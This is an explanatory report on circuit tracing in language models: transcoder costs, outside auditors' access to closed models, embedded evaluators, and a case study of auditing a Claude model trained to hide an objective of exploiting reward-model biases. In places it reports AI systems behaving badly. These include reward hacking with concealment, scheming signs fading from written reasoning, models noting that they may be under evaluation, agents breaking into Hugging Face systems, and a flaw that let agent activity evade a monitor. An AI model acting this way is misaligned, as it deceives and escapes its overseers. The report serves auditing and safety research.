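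Neurons are also useful outside circuit graphs. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that steering open models with selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The neuron graphs still have some of the limits of transcoder graphs. RelP holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs don't show why a head attends where it does. It also treats nonlinearities as constants, which is exact only for the input being traced, and a large change to a neuron may have effects that the graph doesn't predict. So researchers still have to test the graph by intervening in the model.

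Tracing circuits through a model's neurons doesn't reduce the access a tester needs. Arora and colleagues hope that tracing that takes less compute will help independent auditors, but an auditor still needs the model's weights to calculate a neuron's activation, and has to run gradients back through the model to score the neuron's influence.

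## What it costs to trace an openly released model

Anyone can download an open model such as Gemma or Llama and trace it without asking the developer. Tracing still takes compute, storage and people's time. Most of the compute and storage goes into training a transcoder, but one group can train it and share it with everyone else. Reading a graph takes less equipment, but somebody has to read a new one for every prompt.

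### What each step takes from the model

| Step | What it takes from the model | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Training a transcoder | The input and output of every MLP layer, on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens | Once per model |
| Labelling features | Activations on a large sample of text, to find what activates each feature | Once per transcoder |
| Computing a graph | The weights, the activations on one prompt, and a backward pass for each node | Once per prompt |
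| Testing a graph | The ability to change activations while the model runs | Several times per prompt |

Tracing through the model's own neurons, as *ADAG* does, removes the first step but needs the other three.

### Training the transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models, would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, with 2 million features and 1 billion tokens. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, it would take about 3,844 hours. On a machine with eight of these chips, the smaller job would take about a day and the larger one about 20 days. The extra features and tokens alone would make the larger job 7.5 times as long, and the rest of the difference comes from the larger model's longer vectors and additional layers.

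The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. Haiku's size is not public. If it had the same number of layers and vector length as Gemma 2 9B, training the transcoder would have taken 32 times as much compute, or about 120,000 H100 hours.

Depth is expensive because of the decoders. In a model with *L* layers, a feature in the first layer has *L* decoder vectors, one in the second has *L* − 1, and so on. With *N* features in each layer, the total is

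*N* × (*L* + (*L* − 1) + … + 1) = *N* × *L*(*L* + 1)/2

A cross-layer transcoder with *N* features in each of *L* layers has *N* × *L*(*L* + 1)/2 decoder vectors, while a per-layer transcoder has *N* × *L*. For 12 layers, the totals are 78*N* and 12*N*. For 24 layers, they are 300*N* and 24*N*, so doubling the depth makes the cross-layer decoder nearly four times as large.

Training a cross-layer transcoder adjusts all the layers together, so all these vectors have to fit in memory at once. The training software also stores extra numbers for each weight it updates, which Lindsey and colleagues, in their multi-laboratory review, identify as the main bottleneck. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train because a group can train a few layers at a time. The review found that they performed worse than cross-layer ones, but not dramatically.

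Compute doesn't have to grow as fast as memory. Only a small share of features is active on any token, and software can skip the decoder vectors of the rest. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that effective compute therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team splits the decoder across many chips.

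The training data can also take up a great deal of space. According to the multi-laboratory review, storing the activations for 1 billion tokens from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters takes more than 130 terabytes. The model has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. Saving the input and output of each MLP layer, at two bytes per number, gives

10⁹ tokens × 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 terabytes

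Researchers disagree about whether they need to store all these activations. One reason to store them is to shuffle the tokens, so that each training step draws on many different texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders trained without shuffling were significantly worse. Lindsey and colleagues report that skipping it made training less stable but had little effect on the final result. If this second finding holds generally, a group with little disk space can compute activations as needed and then discard them.

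*CLT-Forge*, an open library by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), supports both approaches. For a run on 300 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B, the library compressed the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, with a reconstruction error of 12.5 per cent. Training a transcoder with about a million features took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, scales down to only about 33 H100 hours for the same number of features and tokens. Outside groups may therefore need several times the compute that the estimates suggest.

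### Using transcoders that someone else has trained

Once a transcoder exists, tracing a prompt takes little compute. For their planning study, Hanna and Ameisen computed each graph in a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and in a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. To fit the graphs in memory, they traced from at most the 7,500 most influential features. They estimate that repeating their experiments would take about a day on a single H200, a chip with more memory than the H100. The experiments need at least 40 gigabytes of graphics memory, and they recommend 3 terabytes of disk space.

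Smaller models need less memory. The tutorial for *circuit-tracer* traces Gemma 2 2B on the free chips in Google's Colab service, which have 15 gigabytes. Users of Neuronpedia don't need their own chip, because the website computes the graph and displays it in a browser. Anthropic credits the library to participants in its fellowship programme and the website's tracing interface to Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. People had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site by the time of the multi-laboratory review.

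The largest shared collection is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It includes per-layer transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly 850 times as much as in the Llama example, and training more than 1 trillion parameters in total. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that training the first Gemma Scope, a smaller collection, took about 15 per cent of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

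Even this project has cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer networks from features already trained layer by layer. They went through the layers in order, and for each feature they kept, they excluded the most similar features in later layers.

Outsiders who rely on shared tools depend on the few organisations that can afford to build them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on tools like sparse autoencoders. A similar collection may therefore not follow for later models.

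### "Greater than" in GPT-2

A group that builds its own tools needs to check that they work, and a model that researchers already partly understand is a good place to start. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The model should continue with a two-digit number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied this task in 2023 and found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

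Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers. By the formula above, its decoder has about 2.9 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as GPT-2 small itself. Goodfire then traced the 1711 prompt and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten likeliest answers.

To compare these features with the neurons from 2023, they ran about a hundred versions of the prompt, one for each starting year. For each version, they calculated how much a feature promotes every possible end year:

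contribution to a year = (feature's activation) × (sum of its decoder vectors) · (output vector for that year)

This gives a square chart for each feature, with starting years as rows and end years as columns. In every row, a perfect "greater than" unit would promote the years after the starting year.

The results partly matched those of the earlier study. The most influential features promote later years, and their charts broadly resemble those of the neurons. In ordinary text, these features tend to be active just before the larger number in a sequence. One is also active before a later date in Roman numerals, and another before prices and percentages. The method found these features without the earlier study's laborious experiments.

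But several of the strongest features hardly depend on the starting year. One promotes end years above 12, and especially those above 60, whatever the prompt, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Other features depend on the starting year too narrowly. One contributes only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. Like the features for adding two numbers in Haiku, these look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison.

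The graph also contained features that the 2023 study had not described. One of them promotes even numbers after an odd starting year. In ordinary text, it is active on the "and" of "pros and cons" and the "or" of "right or wrong", so it may represent contrast more generally. Another favours small numbers, which seems to work against the task.

Goodfire suggests that the choice of features explains some of the differences. The 2023 study combined results from many prompts, while Goodfire chose its features from a single graph. Features that handle a war beginning in 1760 would not appear in a graph for 1711. The charts also show each feature separately, although the answer depends on all of them together. Goodfire picked the published examples by hand for their clarity. Its comparison did not include interventions, so it is unclear how much GPT-2 relies on any of these features.

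A tester who could see only GPT-2's token probabilities could run the same hundred prompts and, for each one, add up the probability GPT-2 gives to years later than the starting year. This would show how reliably GPT-2 favors a later year, which the graph for 1711 does not show. It would show the separate preference for even numbers less clearly than the graph does, because every feature affects the same probabilities.

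### Models that read or generate images

Outside groups have also extended the method to images. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced Gemma 3 4B, which can answer questions about pictures. Training its per-layer transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100s, and computing each graph took 20 minutes on one H100. Finding out what the features respond to in a graph with about 1,000 of them took 20 H100 hours, 60 times as much as computing the graph.

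When the model was given a picture of the sum 1 + 2, its middle layers contained visual features for the numeral "3", which suggests that it does part of the calculation with visual features. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers, the model counted five. The graph showed strong features for hands in general, which promoted "five" and outweighed the features for "6". The trace suggests that the error came both from a failure to detect the extra finger and from a learned association between hands and five fingers. A tester could find the error by showing the model pictures, but could not distinguish these causes from the answer alone.

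When Yang and colleagues replaced features for Mars with features for Earth, the output changed to match. However, they ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. This provides weaker evidence than intervening on the original model would, because it partly tests the transcoders.

Tracing an image generator is harder because it runs the same network several times, gradually turning random noise into a picture. In *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), each graph explains one feature at one of these steps and takes up to 40 minutes on an H100. In the graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, which uses four steps, connections from the prompt made up 89.9 per cent of total connection strength at the first step but only 5.4 per cent at the last. Interventions supported this result: suppressing the prompt's "cat" features during the first two steps removed the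 cat from 72.2 per cent of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

The graphs also helped correct a common error. When asked for a white stop sign, the model often draws a red one, because features on the words "stop sign" promote red more strongly than "white" suppresses it. Mazur and colleagues tested eight prompts of this kind. A single annotator judged the pictures without knowing how each had been produced. The unaltered model produced the requested colour 36.2 per cent of the time. Suppressing the "red" feature and three others from the graph raised this to 82.1 per cent.

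Choosing the three extra features by how often they were active together with "red" worked almost as well, at 76.7 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. The features from the graph destroyed the object in 13.8 per cent of pictures, compared with 21.7 per cent for the others. So tracing had a modest benefit over a simpler method here.

These graphs are also incomplete. Error nodes carried 30 per cent of the input to features in the image part of the network. Mazur and colleagues left out 38 of the model's 57 blocks because they could not afford to train transcoders for them.

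### The time it takes to read a graph

Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that understanding one takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. This is slightly more than the one or two hours Lindsey and colleagues gave for a practised researcher. At two hours each, reading the graphs by hand for the 100 questions about capitals that Patel and colleagues traced would have taken 200 hours.

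Exploratory work takes longer because most graphs don't produce a useful finding. Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs, examining 50 to 100 nodes in each, to find the cases they report. Their count is especially useful because case studies seldom include the number of discarded graphs.

Longer texts are a bigger problem. Current models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Anthropic expects that tracing such reasoning will require a better method and perhaps help from AI in reading the results. According to the multi-laboratory review, what graphs of such long texts would look like is an open question.

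Language models can already help interpret circuits. Draye and colleagues built automatic labelling of circuit components into *CLT-Forge*, while Patel and colleagues and *ADAG* automated both labelling and grouping.

These methods save labour but can require more compute. Yang and colleagues considered automatic labelling too expensive for their image features and relied on experts instead. They computed activations only for the features in the graph they were studying, and added a few dozen pictures of the same subject. For a graph about a sea otter, adding 30 otter pictures made the features much easier to interpret.

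Besides labelling and grouping, someone still has to decide which paths matter and design interventions that could prove the explanation wrong. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether AI agents could take over the whole process, including the tests. They also propose measuring the time from first noticing a behaviour to reaching a correct, tested explanation. This would allow a fair comparison with methods that take less work, such as trying a well-chosen set of prompts.

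### The largest model outsiders can readily trace

As of May 2026, the largest model on *circuit-tracer*'s list of supported models is Gemma 3 27B, which has per-layer transcoders. The largest with a cross-layer transcoder is OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Tracing the Gemma 3 models requires an experimental version of the software that is slower and uses more memory.

Hanna and Ameisen described their study of planning in language models, which went up to 14 billion parameters, as the largest of its kind on open models. They noted that circuit research above 8 billion parameters was rare, and that work with transcoder features was especially scarce because few open transcoders existed for large models.

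Model size also limits which behaviours outsiders can study. Hanna and Ameisen could not examine tasks such as those that led Haiku to produce misleading chains of thought, because Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters performed poorly on them. A group that wants to trace such behaviour in a larger open model may have to train its own transcoders or use the model's neurons.

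## Closed models and who may look inside them

Outsiders with enough chips and storage can trace an open model as they please. No amount of equipment lets them trace a closed model on their own, such as the current Claude and GPT models, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. An auditor, regulator or academic can send the model prompts through an interface, but can examine its internals only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to give access.

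### What an interface returns

Besides text, some interfaces return the model's written reasoning or token probabilities, or let customers fine-tune a copy of the model. None of this gives access to activations, which every step of circuit tracing needs, from training the transcoder to testing the graph.

Token probabilities come closest to the internals, because the model computes them from the final residual stream. If *x* is that stream, with *d* numbers, and *W* is the output matrix, then

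logits = *Wx*

A model may have 100,000 logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. But *x* has only *d* numbers, so the logits from all possible prompts lie in a space of at most *d* dimensions. Someone who collects enough of them can count the dimensions to find the model's width. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Carlini and colleagues worked out such details from log-probabilities. The width alone doesn't help with tracing, because it doesn't show how the layers produced *x*.

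A tester could train a second model on the closed model's answers and trace that one instead. The graph would describe the second model, which might reach the same answers by different steps. A transcoder is also an imitation, but researchers can check it against the original model's activations.

### Why developers keep internals private

Theft of the weights is probably the worst outcome for a developer, because a thief can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards. Remote access adds another route for theft. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers who compromise an evaluator's access could copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert backdoors.

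Developers also want to protect trade secrets, such as a model's architecture and training methods. Some of this knowledge is unwritten, such as how engineers approach a security problem. An evaluator who works with several developers could pass it on unintentionally.

Some kinds of access would help people misuse a model. Evaluators sometimes test a version without refusal training, and a dishonest evaluator could use it to prepare a cyberattack. Gradients help both auditors and attackers find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards more quickly.

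A developer that hosts outsiders also has to vet them, set up their computers, supervise them and answer their questions. Their findings can create legal trouble too. For example, a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on a risk that its competitors can avoid.

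Some of these reasons count more against circuit tracing than others. An auditor can trace a model without a copy of the weights if someone else runs the calculations on them. Trade secrets are harder to protect because a transcoder imitates the MLP layers, so an auditor who kept a copy of one would have an approximation of a large part of the model.

### Whether auditors need more than answers

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It argues that a model has far too many possible inputs for auditors to cover, so testing from outside is unreliable for finding backdoors and other rare failures. Outside testing also prevents auditors from studying components separately. For example, an auditor who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer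 that knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. According to the paper, the publicly known voluntary audits in early 2024 gave outsiders only black-box access and some documentation.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. This access works for any kind of system, shows how the system really behaves, and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so its minimum for every audit is compatible with the position that rigorous audits require deeper access.

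In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each network saw, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had. For each combination, they kept the best score across several designs. If two combinations score equally well, an auditor can trade one resource for another, such as access to a hidden layer for more queries.

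| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditor |
| Detecting that a developer had reported the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output |

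Access to more layers did not always help the auditor with kinds of lies it had not seen in training, but using a larger auditor still did. The scores are lower bounds, because a better design might score higher with the same resources.

These results weaken the idea that more access always improves an audit, but they do not offer a substitute for circuit tracing. Goyal and colleagues' auditors judge whether a reply is a lie, while a trace is supposed to explain how the model arrived at it. Tracing also requires the model's activations, which auditors cannot get by sending more queries.

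Since 2024, testers have also gained more access to models' written reasoning. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that automated monitors caught 80 per cent of the behaviour they were meant to catch when they could read the reasoning, and 52 per cent when they could not. This advantage may not last. According to tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's Astra model is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. It is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. If this trend continues, the case for examining activations will become stronger.

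### What the rules require

In the European Union, developers can choose to sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include requesting access to models, start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could therefore obtain access that a developer refuses to academics.

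Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions: one for companies that can show their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

The code asks for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. It does say that this may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose a level of access for each:

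| Standard in the code | Proposed access to the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Prompts and outputs | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| State of the art | Also logits, fine-tuning and some activations | A significant jump in capability |
| More innovative | Full activations and gradients, with the ability to change internal states | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

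Only the last level allows full circuit tracing. If this interpretation is right, then for most releases a company can comply with the code without letting anyone trace its model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law, but the audit need not involve a model's activations. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

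### The access evaluators receive

Most outside evaluators test a model through an interface before its release. Developers have gradually expanded this access. OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 secure access to early checkpoints, versions saved during training. Other evaluators have received models without the usual safeguards. But access to internals remained "highly limited" at the start of 2026, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and depended on the developer's discretion.

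Evaluators also have little time. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At one or two hours per graph, one person could read 20 to 40 graphs in a 40-hour week, but only if the developer already had a transcoder for the model.

Even a long test just before release can come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before releasing it, and proposes that evaluators work inside the companies.

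### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluation organisation METR tried this first. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one software setting could mislabel an agent's activity, making the system much less likely to check it. METR thought this flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

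METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, then investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. Three researchers had six days to address seven questions agreed in advance, using about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not have traced its circuits either.

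In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access". More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask that evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and disclose what access they had.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

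- Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert their developer's controls. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a research organisation, will review the company's own alignment tests over six weeks, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
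- Goodfire will analyse model internals.

Goodfire's assessment is the closest to circuit tracing. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The assessment may well make the models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than a report from an auditor whose first duty is to outsiders.

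In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), other critics said that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

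Under the publication terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If similar terms applied to a circuit trace, readers might learn the conclusion without seeing the features or graph behind it.

### Tracing without handing over the weights

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which outsiders can run any experiment they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model's parameters. They list mechanistic interpretability among the methods this allows. Neuronpedia already offers something similar for open models.

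A developer would still have to decide what leaves its servers. A graph for one prompt reveals relatively little, but training a transcoder requires activations from hundreds of millions of tokens or more. If outsiders could export that much data, they might use it to reconstruct parts of the model. It would be safer to train the transcoder on the developer's servers and keep it there.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines the security of such remote evaluations. One option is a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment that lets evaluators run tests without seeing the underlying data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues mention that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that privacy tools in general need to become more efficient for large computations.

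Secure rooms let outsiders inspect a system without giving them access over the internet. In US patent cases, experts can read source code on the owner's secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies removed. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. Read-only access would not be enough for circuit tracing, because interventions have to change activations. But they don't change the stored weights, so a developer could allow them without risk to the model itself.

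In the most restricted arrangement, outsiders specify a test and the developer runs it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with this arrangement for tests on checkpoints. For a trace, the auditor could choose the prompts, decide which features to suppress and write down the expected effect in advance. The developer would return the graph, the size of its error terms and the measured effect.

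This would protect the weights well, but the auditor would have to trust the developer. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, a dishonest developer reports the response to a different input, and access to hidden layers helped most in catching the deception. A developer running a trace for someone else could make the same substitution. An auditor could guard against this by having an evaluator on site repeat a random sample of the traces.

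### Traces that outsiders cannot repeat

Anthropic published interactive graphs for many of its Haiku cases, so readers can inspect the features and connections. They can't compute a new graph, try a different transcoder or run an intervention that Anthropic left out. This is a serious limitation because the published cases come from the roughly one prompt in four where the method gave satisfying insight, and readers can't trace a new sample of prompts to see how typical those cases are.

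Evaluators need the same version of a model even to check its behaviour. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators keep access to a version after a newer one replaces it. They argue that this would allow independent replication and make it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

Outsiders can repeat the method on open models. The multi-laboratory review by Lindsey and colleagues reports that several groups rebuilt the software and reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs were generally sensible, though some components were uninterpretable and some steps were missing. The behaviours and mechanisms in the small open models they studied were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. These replications are good evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but they cannot confirm any particular claim about Haiku.

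### From one model to another

Some findings from Haiku carry over to open models, such as the middle step through Texas and the features shared between languages, but others often don't. Most of the open models tested did not use the line break to plan a rhyme, and components that favour answering a question acted before those that favour declining, nearly the reverse of the order in Haiku.

So the broad outline of a computation seems to transfer between models better than the location or order of its steps. The evidence is uneven because the studies used different prompts and methods, which may account for some of the apparent differences between models. Size also matters, as the Qwen-3 results on planning showed, so the absence of a mechanism from a small open model is only weak evidence that a much larger closed model lacks it.

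Two versions of the same model can also differ. A stated harmful purpose disrupted Haiku's multiple-choice answers but not the base model's, so tracing the base model would not have shown the interference.

Models can change considerably within a single training run. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote that it might be under evaluation rose from 2 to over 20 per cent. They also warn that signs of scheming can appear during training and then disappear from the model's reasoning before release. A model may change during the 20 business days that the EU code allows for testing, so evaluators may examine a different version from the one the public receives.

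A developer could measure how long its traces stay valid by repeating the same set on each new version of the model. If the traces used neurons, the developer would have to match neurons between versions by what they do, since further training can change a neuron's role.

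## Finding a hidden objective with and without internals

For most models, nobody knows what an audit should find, so it is hard to measure how much an auditor gains from access to internals. To measure this, researchers train a known fault into a model and ask others to find it. The best-studied example is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025).

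### Training a model to please its graders

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and the chat model can learn to exploit them during training. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that exploited such mistakes as a general objective and concealed that objective.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. The model first learned from text that included invented documents about a fictional study by Oxford researchers. The study claimed to find 52 preferences common to all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of answers that tell the user to see a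 doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases in its answers and penalised it for mentioning them.

The researchers kept the other five biases out of the second stage. One was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Nobody rewarded the model for writing such verses, but it wrote them more often as training on the other biases continued. It also acted on new biases that the researchers described only in a prompt. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not do this, so the researchers concluded that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

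### The 2025 auditing game

Four teams investigated the model without knowing about its objective or training. They had to report any worrying behaviour and find its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and did not find the objective.

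The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure does not by itself show that auditors need white-box access. The data contained documents that described the biases outright. A team that could search the data but had no access to the weights might have found the biases quickly, but no team had that combination. Only one team was limited to prompts, so its failure could also reflect skill or luck.

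### Attribution graphs of the same model

Anthropic's researchers also traced this model's circuits. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on pretraining text, which included the invented documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. In that text, one feature was active almost only on passages about the study or its biases. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements in its chat format, and the feature was active on every one. Without the chat format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features behaved similarly, though one was active in only 19 of the 100 chats.

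In the graphs, features for reward model biases and features for the subject of the request together promoted the biased additions. The table shows the results of suppressing the bias features.

| Request | Biased addition | Normal rate | Rate after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | A rhyme about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| A list of top law schools | Advice to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
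| The same list | A reminder to vote | 56% | 0% |

The model was trained to show 47 of the biases, including the reminder to vote, but not the other five, which include the rhyme and the emergency advice. The same features contributed to both the trained and untrained biases, which supports the idea of a general strategy.

The model also named chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the support for "chocolate" came from features that are active in recipes generally, such as ones for herbs, so training had apparently also taught the model to suggest chocolate in recipes without relying on the bias features. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

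A tester with only prompts could find these odd additions by asking such questions repeatedly and counting how often they appear, but would find it harder to see that chocolate, voting and verses about verses have a common cause. The graphs connect them, but the researchers already knew the objective, and the transcoder's training data included the documents that described it. The graphs therefore show how a known objective operates but provide little evidence about whether tracing would have uncovered it. The researchers warn that in a safety audit, their method could easily miss the computation that matters.

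### AI agents take over the search

Unlike people, AI agents can play the game repeatedly, because each fresh copy starts without knowing the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and often lost because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. It had also used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may overstate the agent's ability.

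Some of the help from the interpretability tools came from the training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. An autoencoder with a feature for the invented study can lead an auditor to those documents much as a search engine would.

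Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage in 2026. They trained a new sparse autoencoder and a natural-language reader, a copy of the model that describes an activation in ordinary prose, on general text only. They then gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different sets of tools. To win, the agent's report had to list the model's odd behaviours and also establish that the model had learned of them as documented faults of reward models.

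Agents with the readings could win without any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations across the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, whether or not the agent had training data. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

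Agents that could search only the pretraining text still found the invented study almost at once, and the readings added nothing. Agents with the complete training data did worse because they mostly searched data from the later training stages, where they expected to find the cause.

The result is good evidence that internals can replace training data in this game, but the conditions were favourable. The reader began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held knowledge of the invented study. A real auditor with white-box access could do the same, but it would be unclear how much of a description came from the activation and how much from the reader. The activations also came from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward model biases. Readings from a later layer often mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. The readings also did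 not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours themselves.

### Investigating with prompts and outputs alone

Testers without internals have methods of their own for tracing an output to a cause. The simplest is to change one element of the prompt. The tester takes a prompt that produces the behaviour, writes a second version that differs in one respect, runs both many times and compares the rates:

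effect = (rate with the element) − (rate without it)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number, while without the formula it always gave an odd one. This shows that the formula caused the change, although the model never mentioned it. But the effect was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

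The same comparison can check for a bias. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on medical questions with and without the feature that should trigger the bias. One model with an age bias chose the more aggressive treatment on 72 per cent of the questions about young patients. They audited only models that met a threshold on both sets of questions, since a model that recommended aggressive treatment for everyone would have no age bias.

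This method depends on researchers suspecting the right part of the prompt. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the message, and the model still answered in Russian. The test ruled out the obvious explanation but did not suggest another.

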